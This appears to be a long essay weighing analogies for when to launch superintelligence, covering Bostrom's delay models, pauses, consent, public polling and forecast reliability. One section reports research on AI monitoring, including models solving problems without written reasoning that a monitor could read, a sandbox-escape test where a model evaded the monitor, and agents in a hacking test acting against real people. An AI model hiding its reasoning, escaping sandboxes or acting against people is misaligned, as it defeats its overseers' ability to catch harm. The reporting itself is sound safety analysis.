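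Bostrom's refinements change the calculated wait considerably. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the wait falls to zero. If, in addition, each extra year counts for less the more years a person already has, the wait rises to 1.1 years.

### Pausing at the last stage

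The simple formula assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a constant rate. In a more realistic version, Bostrom divides the wait into the time until a system is ready to launch and any deliberate pause after that. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, probe how it fails, and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow later, as the easy problems run out.

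In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now, and the risk falls during a pause at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. A pause of 1.3 years therefore cuts the risk almost in half. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. If nearly finished AI doubled the death rate by making the world more dangerous, the best pause for a starting risk of 20 percent would fall to less than seven months.

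These pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of safety progress drops, at 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years. Bostrom chose those dates for illustration, so the model gives a good reason to pause while safety research is moving fast but very little reason to think the research will keep moving fast for 1.3 years.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can speed up the first stage, building the system. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, and the risk starts at 20 percent. The best plan is to build the system immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. If the risk starts at 80 percent, it is better not to hurry. This is the reasoning behind his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth." It depends on the pause happening, because a developer who builds the system early and then can't pause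 has lost five years of safety research with no benefit in return.

In the last variant, nobody knows the system's probability of causing a catastrophe, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. The developers run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. This test is weak because a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

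Even so, the tests help a little. In the scenario above, they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the later years, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raise the risk slightly. Instead of picking a date in advance, the developers launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which is the difference between 91 and 89 in the single-test example.

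### Whether rivals allow a pause

The heart patient decides when to have the operation. No single developer has that much control over superintelligence, because another may launch first.

The calculation in the first example changes if a rival might launch an untested system while the careful developers wait, and if the first launch determines the outcome. If the rival's system is as safe as their own, waiting is still worthwhile as long as the chance of a rival launch is below 50 percent. If the rival is more careless and its system has a 20 percent chance of ending in ruin, the limit falls to about 8 percent. Careful developers therefore have the most reason to hurry when they think their competitors are reckless, and their competitors may think the same about them.

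In the first of Bostrom's three kinds of pause, the leading developer uses its lead to do extra safety work. He finds this fairly attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has measured a related gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. On hacking tasks, recent open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If superintelligence follows the same pattern, a leader could pause for 3.6 months but not 1.3 years without open-weight developers overtaking it, though its closest rivals would catch up sooner.

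Competition already seems to be reducing the time for testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers say they get far less time with new models before release than they used to.

The second kind of pause is a government moratorium, like the one Sanders has proposed for the United States, and the third is an international ban. Both could last longer than a company's lead, but Bostrom thinks they could also go wrong in more ways. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Development may move to secret programs, to less cooperative countries, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. The system needed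 to enforce a ban could become oppressive, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

The list is a useful warning about badly designed pauses, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and some of them are unlikely to occur together. For example, a pause that rivals soon break is unlikely to last forever. Bostrom partly accepts this. He compares endless postponement to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off, and he thinks competition would probably prevent it unless a single developer or international body were in charge.

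He also suggests a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about level when dangerous systems came within reach, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centers were idle. That would give the careful side more time without reducing its lead, which it can't achieve alone.

AISI's pause in its most dangerous tests is a small example of a pause that ended as planned. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It stopped its most dangerous tests and promised to tighten internet access, monitor tests as they run, and rethink their design. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made those changes by October 1 and could resume most of the work. It helped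 that AISI had said in advance what had to change before it restarted. But a government institute has no competitor trying to take its customers, so we can learn little from its experience about whether a company could do the same.

### Whether safety improves with time

Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense because surgeons get better. Bostrom's formula likewise assumes that the probability of catastrophe falls each year. Nobody can measure that probability directly, but there is evidence about one of the main methods of controlling AI, in which a second AI reads an agent's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it does harm.

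During 2026 this method became less reliable. In March, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor," but warned that this might not last. In May, Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, gave the personal view that oversight was "pretty decent" but would probably get harder. By October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that rapid AI progress had outpaced several oversight practices. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

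*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning would miss all of that thinking. In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

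That 45 percent overstates the immediate danger. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. Even then, the model refused in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped undetected in at most about a sixth of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT did less well at escaping, at 32 percent. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

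A model with good goals would be safe even if nobody could monitor it. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved," so oversight matters a great deal for now. At the least, its findings make it hard to assume that the risk falls by 10 percent a year while development continues as usual.

AISI compared older models with newer, more capable ones, so its results show what happens when developers keep building. The obvious remedy is to stop building more capable models while safety research catches up. The results aren't an argument for haste, though Bostrom's formula, taken literally, would make them one. Under the formula, if the risk isn't falling, waiting gains nothing, and it is best to launch at once unless the risk is above about 97 percent. The results don't refute Bostrom's idea that research on one finished system could go quickly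 during a pause. But they do suggest that the system may be hard to test by then, and a test that misses half of the dangerous systems may not be worth the wait.

### Comparisons that allow waiting

Most of the everyday comparisons allow someone to wait, but they differ in what the wait gains and costs.

| Source case | What waiting gains | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful plane | An inspection, a repair or another plane | A late arrival |
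| Taxi at the open bridge | A closed bridge | Five minutes |
| New medicine | The results of clinical trials | The lives of some patients who need it now |
| Heart operation | Perhaps a better surgeon | A growing risk of a fatal heart attack |
| Russian roulette | Nothing | Nothing |

The plane and taxi analogies make waiting look almost harmless because they leave out the people who die in the meantime. Russell's comparison with medicines is better here, because regulators know that people can die waiting for a slow trial to finish and usually insist on the trial anyway.

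The Russian roulette analogy is a poor argument for a pause, although Hunt and Yampolskiy use it that way. A player who waits a year still faces the same number of loaded chambers. The analogy fits their belief that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, but if they are right, the sensible advice is never to build one. People who want a pause so that researchers can make AI safer need an analogy in which the danger can shrink.

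In the house insurance and seat belt analogies, waiting means putting off the precaution. A homeowner can't buy a policy once the fire has started, and safety research that begins after the launch is also too late. These analogies are therefore a good reason to start the research early, whatever one thinks about the launch date. Sanders' runaway train is different because it keeps moving if nobody acts. If AI development is like that, deciding to wait isn't enough, because a pause takes deliberate effort.

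The heart patient is the closest match, because waiting is possible and may help but has a serious downside. But the patient has no rivals. A fair comparison would add a second, less careful surgeon who plans to operate within a few months whether or not the patient agrees. The patient might then reasonably let the first surgeon operate sooner than they would like, but they would have an even better reason to ask the police to stop the second.

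## Who bears the risk and who has agreed to it

A heart patient who consents to an operation risks only their own life, as does a person who plays Russian roulette alone. Developers who launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who had never heard of it. A reader can test an analogy on this point by asking who would die if things went wrong and whether those people accepted the risk.

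The plane analogy represents consent poorly, because passengers choose to board. It would fit better if the airline had put the whole population on the plane overnight. The taxi analogy is closer, since the driver would endanger the passengers too. But as Häggström points out, that driver at least asks permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk.

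The developers would also die in the catastrophe, which gives them some reason to be careful. But someone who cares only about their own survival will ignore the other eight billion deaths, and Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might get more than their share of the "profits and glory."

### How people judge risks they didn't choose

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much choice affects the risks people accept. He assumed that society had found a roughly correct balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident statistics would show what people accept. He concluded that the public accepts risks from voluntary activities roughly 1,000 times as great as those it tolerates from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, give skiing as an example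 of a voluntary risk and food preservatives as an example of an involuntary one.

If that ratio held for AI, people who would accept a 10 percent chance of death from an operation they chose would accept only a 1 in 10,000 chance from an AI launch that somebody else chose. Even the 97 percent limit in Bostrom's simplest model would fall to about 0.1 percent.

But the figure of 1,000 is shaky. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his line for involuntary risks rested on four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to the other three, it crossed the curve for voluntary risks, and where the curves cross, people would accept both kinds of risk equally. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control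 and the chance to avoid a risk matter a good deal, but they didn't think anyone could derive a ratio from so few points.

Other researchers asked people directly. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. Such studies supported his claim that people tolerate more risk from things that benefit them more. But according to Slovic and colleagues, they also showed that voluntariness is only one of several influences. People also care whether a risk is familiar, whether they can control it, whether it could kill many at once, how well anyone understands it, and whether the danger and the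 benefits fall on the same people.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), participants rated skiing 1.57, commercial flying 2.88, surgery 3.99 and nuclear power 5.08. Surgery, the standard example of a risk people consent to, was rated almost exactly at the midpoint, perhaps because patients seldom feel they have much choice.

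Participants' answers don't fit Starr's rule well either. They wanted skiing, the most voluntary activity on the list, to be at least seven times safer, but they were roughly content with pesticides, which they rated among the least voluntary. They judged perceived danger, whereas Starr used death statistics, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. The activities they called involuntary were also mostly the ones they thought hard to control, so it's difficult to tell whether people object to the lack of choice or the lack of control. Superintelligence would be involuntary, hard to control, new and possibly catastrophic, so people have several reasons to dislike it even if consent counts for little. These studies describe only what people tolerate, which may differ from what anyone has a right to impose on them.

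### Consent from eight billion people

In medicine, informed consent means that the doctor explains the risks and the patient can refuse. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman, too, needs the informed consent of the people he puts at risk, but then cites a problem raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Hardly any large project could go ahead if everyone it affected could veto it. But without a veto, Hansson thinks, people's agreement shouldn't be called "informed consent", because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out."

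If everyone had to consent to a risk, a refusal rate of one in a billion would still produce eight vetoes among eight billion people. Häggström accepts that such a rule would have stopped the technological progress that made the world rich. A town doesn't ask each resident before it builds a road, although the traffic will probably kill someone eventually. Residents can reasonably tolerate that because they all use the road and each runs a very small risk. A 10 percent chance of death from superintelligence isn't small, and nobody can promise that everyone would share its benefits.

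A person who vetoes the gamble also decides for others, such as a dying 80-year-old who would gladly take it and now loses the chance. This loss is real, and people who argue for a ban on grounds of consent often leave it out. But it doesn't make the two sides' claims equally strong, because few people would say that a patient's right to accept a dangerous operation includes a right to demand one that could also kill the neighbors.

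Häggström falls back on democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025, Häggström saw neither condition met. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström sets a more definite standard, the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent."

There is no world election in which to seek that agreement. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, so even a fair and well-informed American vote would leave out nearly everyone at risk. It would also leave out children, who have the most years to lose. Some opponents of the leading companies have gone to court instead. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according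 to the Claims Journal. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices.

### Polls as evidence of consent

Polls give a rough idea of whether Americans would agree to the risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent favored independent safety standards for AI companies. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

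Support for a ban is less clear. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) is about the pause and ban that Sanders proposed in September 2026. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

The alternatives offered probably explain part of the difference. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gives the main results, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Voters had to choose between two policies in each question.

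| Choice offered | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

A campaigner could truthfully report either that these voters reject a ban by three to one or that they want one by nearly four to one. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans don't consent to companies building superintelligence as they please, but that many might agree to it under strict safety rules.

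It is also unclear whether that agreement would be informed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of US adults thought there was at least a 61 percent chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its wording encourages worried answers, since few people expect good results from anything without proper safeguards. In a longer analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under half of adults could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately judge its ability to avoid being shut down. Adults who knew more about AI were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop it, so informing people better might not lead more of them to consent.

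A pollster asking about Bostrom's gamble would have to state both the chance of dying and the years of life people could gain. Häggström expects that people would most likely respond with ridicule.

### The old and the young

People who agreed on every fact could still want different launch dates. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than healthy, comfortable people should.

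His delay formula can show how far apart they are. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and safety work lowers it by 10 percent a year. In the table, only a person's life expectancy without superintelligence changes.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 50% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

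An immediate launch gives everyone in the table a life expectancy of 700 years. If the launch comes after 12.7 years, life expectancy rises to about 1,000 years for the person with 60 years left, but falls to about 300 for the person with 9 years left, who will probably die before the launch.

The formula may understate the conflict. It assumes a constant yearly chance of dying, which gives the person with 60 years left a 19 percent chance of dying during the 12.7-year wait. The real chance is below 1 percent at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so someone that age could accept a much longer wait.

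Even if people also think of their parents and children, no date is best for everyone, so whoever picks one will lower some people's life expectancy to raise others'. A heart patient never has to make that choice between people, because the patient both takes the risk and gets the extra years.

### Priority for the worst off

One way to settle such conflicts is to give extra weight to the people who are worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors speed, because the worst off have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who could wait longer. He answers that their youth narrows the gap in average remaining years of life between poor and rich countries but doesn't close it.

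Who gets extra weight depends on what counts as being badly off. If it means having few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If it means having lived few years so far, the young get extra weight, which favors waiting. Bostrom thinks the second measure is a mistake. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the child has the stronger claim to it.

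He also discusses the "full cup" view, on which a life is more or less complete at about 70 and further years add little. On this view, the centuries that superintelligence might bring are worth much less, and the young have the most to lose because they haven't had their 70 years yet. The best launch date would then be considerably later. Bostrom answers that people hold the view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

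That study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it also counts against his claim that the sick have less to lose. Patients who wouldn't give up two months out of twelve for excellent health may not be eager to risk their lives on a 50 percent chance, even if success would also bring a much longer life.

The prioritarian argument has another weakness. Bostrom identifies the worst off by how their lives would go without superintelligence. But if the launch fails, the children it kills will have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to the lives that actually turn out worst has a strong reason to go slowly.

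### The patient's wishes

A LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom's calculations turn the surgery analogy into an odd operation in which a planner decides whether and when to cut without considering the patient's preferences. A defender could reply that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström calls this paternalism. He can accept some kinds of paternalism, but not the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

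Bostrom replied to the reader that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the tradeoffs can help them make it. In the same way, someone can analyze a launch without settling who ought to decide on it. The reply is partly fair, because a good surgeon also estimates the odds, but the surgeon then asks for the patient's consent. Bostrom thinks the process for deciding about superintelligence probably won't be fully legitimate. If it isn't, developers could easily treat his numbers as a substitute for the consent they were supposed to inform.

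### Killing 97 percent for certain

For most of the paper, the catastrophe probability is the chance that everyone dies. In footnote 21, Bostrom adds that it can also stand for the share of the population expected to die at launch. Another LessWrong reader worked out what this implies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give each of the rest 1,400 years of life. The average would be 3 percent of 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 people can expect now. So a launch that kills almost 7.8 billion people to benefit 240 million satisfies the go/no-go rule.

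The reader thought that nearly everyone would find this horrible, and that Bostrom's original gamble is worse. Survivors of the massacre could have children and humanity would go on, whereas the gamble has a 97 percent chance of ending humanity. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the massacre. The reader applied the same argument to Bostrom's more cautious models. For example, launching at a 19 percent risk corresponds to killing 1.5 billion people for certain.

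Bostrom repeated that the rule doesn't show what is acceptable and gave two other answers. The first was that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good or bad. The second was that the massacre would leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance.

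Both answers may be right, but they rely on moral considerations that the sum leaves out, which was the reader's complaint. The first answer also understates the launch, since a developer who switches on a system with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue. In both cases, the people at risk haven't agreed to it. If all eight billion people had freely entered the draw, it would still be a terrible bet for most of them, but it would be much harder to call it mass murder. Their agreement would make the same difference to the launch.

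## Whether the odds are known

Anyone can work out the odds of dying in Russian roulette by opening the revolver and counting the rounds. A heart surgeon who has lost 20 patients in 1,000 bypass operations can quote a 2 percent risk, and the true figure for similar patients is unlikely to be far outside 1 to 3 percent. There is no such record for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has launched a superintelligence. A reader can test an analogy on this point by asking where the odds in the everyday case come from, and whether the odds of catastrophe come from a similar source.

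Most of the everyday comparisons match AI risk poorly because their odds are known. Home insurers have records of many thousands of fires, and the imaginary Boeing has a one-in-ten chance of disaster only because the story stipulates it. An operation that nobody has tried before is a closer match. When Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart in 1967, he had no death rate to quote.

### Risk and uncertainty

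In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from past cases, from uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual for either. One of his examples of risk was a champagne maker, who can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Economists now often call Knight's uncertainty "ambiguity", meaning that the odds themselves are uncertain.

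Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people's choices depend partly on whether they know the odds. In his example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player names a color, draws one ball, and wins $100 if it matches. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever color they have to name. No single estimate of the second urn's mixture explains this. If they avoid that urn when betting on red because they think fewer than half its balls are red, they should prefer it when betting on black. They seem to dislike not knowing the odds, separately from any dislike of bad odds.

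A speaker who compares superintelligence to a plane with a "10 percent" chance of crashing replaces unknown odds with known ones. Listeners then judge a plane with a definite crash rate, although the danger from superintelligence may be anywhere in a wide range.

### The survey behind the plane comparison

In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the New York Times whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. They took the figure from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them responded, some only in part.

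One question asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10 percent, so about half the people who answered gave at least that. But the question went only to a random subset of the 738. It set no deadline, and it covered a permanent loss of control as well as death, whereas a plane crash kills everyone on board. The respondents had published research papers, but they were not necessarily building any system that might become dangerous.

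Another subset answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI, whatever the cause. The broader outcome must be at least as likely as the narrower one, yet the median answer was only 5 percent. AI Impacts suggests that this was either noise or the common mistake of judging a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Either way, the plane analogy could just as honestly have used a 5 percent chance of crashing.

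The median of 5 percent is the middle respondent's estimate of the risk, not the share of researchers who are worried. In the same survey, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad" in the long run, and 25 percent gave it no chance.

Researchers worried about AI may have been more willing to answer the surveys. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* responds that the surveys usually paid participants. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey also reached the last page. This is good evidence that few people left when they saw questions about extinction, but it doesn't cover those who never started. In 2022, about 83 percent of the people contacted never responded.

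### Newer surveys and the gap between groups

The broader question went to many more researchers in the 2023 survey, and 1,321 answered it. The median answer was again 5 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

Forecasters disagree just as widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They had months to persuade each other and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert's final estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

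| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | Middle 90%: 0 to 70% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25 to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half: about 0 to 1% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5 to 15.8% |

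The last row comes from Kauk, who put the researchers' question to 241 AI models in November 2026. The models' close agreement is not much evidence about the danger, since they learned from overlapping texts, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that someone who asks a chatbot may conclude that there is a consensus when people have not reached one.

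Some estimates are far higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent beforehand. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from individual researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

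Williams's condition makes his number a forecast of what happens if governments do nothing. Most of the other figures have no such condition, so they presumably include each person's guess about what governments and companies will do. Someone might give a low estimate only because they expect strict regulation, so quoting that estimate as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake. The chance of dying at Russian roulette doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

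Someone who trusts all 1,321 researchers equally and must make a single decision should use the mean of their answers, not the median. The mean is 16.2 percent, almost exactly the revolver's one in six. But it averages the answers of researchers who think the danger is zero and researchers who think it is overwhelming, whereas anyone can work out the revolver's odds by counting its chambers.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

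Although nobody can check a forecast of extinction and then learn from it, people can check forecasts of AI progress. Todd (2026) did this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

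Todd, like most forecasters, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most predictions were lower, but AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel was closer, though still cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

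Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent. The actual score was 40.7 percent. The same respondents, however, underestimated AI's score on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

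Expert opinion can also shift quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, while those surveyed in 2023 put the date at 2047. It also warns that differently worded questions have produced substantially different answers.

The superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of extinction, and they have also underestimated AI progress the most. This is a reason to trust their low figure less, but it doesn't prove the figure is too low, because predicting how soon AI will prove theorems is different from predicting whether it will turn against people. Still, a forecaster who gave a low figure because they expected slow progress should now raise it.

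### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is a record of similar cases, and they think no past event is similar enough. The second is a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extend the pattern, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgment, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had often been right before.

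Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record wouldn't do much to show that their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a person who calls a one-in-a-million danger a 1 percent danger can still have an excellent record.

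They suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report numbers near the top of their range, since one popular rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. This last argument is weak because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, such a rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of their range. A few alarming possibilities can raise that average, but it is still the right number to use for a single decision.

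Their political argument is stronger. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10 percent isn't one. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

The blogger Scott Alexander had already criticized a related argument in a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. He gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the reasoning that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a huge alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no record of earlier visits and no theory of what aliens want, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ship was harmless.

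Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy outright. They never call AI safe, and they largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events. But although they say a policy should suit different estimates of the risk, the one they single out is that it is negligible. One of their readers asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase" the danger, which is a confident claim about something they consider too uncertain to estimate.

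The reader is right that people who might be killed by a new technology are owed an explanation too. "Nobody knows the odds" is no better a reason for exposing them to it than for banning it. But the warning about precision in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay still holds. A 10 percent probability of catastrophe shouldn't be given the same authority as a surgeon's death rate.

### One flight and ten flights

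Unknown odds are not always worse than known ones. Suppose a new plane is equally likely to be a good one, which crashes on 1 percent of flights, or a bad one, which crashes on 19 percent. For a single flight, the risk is the average, 10 percent, the same as on a plane with a known 10 percent crash rate. Over several flights, the risks on the two planes differ.

| Flights | Chance of surviving them all, known 10% | Chance of surviving them all, 1% or 19% |
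|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% |

A good plane has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten flights (0.99<sup>10</sup>) and a bad one has a 12 percent chance (0.81<sup>10</sup>), so the average is 51 percent. Each safe landing makes it more likely that the plane is good. After ten, that probability has risen from 50 to 88 percent, and the risk on the next flight has fallen to about 3 percent. On the plane with the known rate, the passenger learns nothing from ten safe landings, and the eleventh flight is as dangerous as the first.

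This helps with repeated releases of similar AI models, but not with a single launch, since nobody gets to learn from that launch if it ends in disaster.

An inspector who grounded the bad planes before takeoff would reduce passengers' risk to 1 percent. But if every plane had the same 10 percent chance of crashing through bad luck, an inspector would have nothing to find. So a test is worth waiting for only when the odds are unknown.

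### Choosing without known odds

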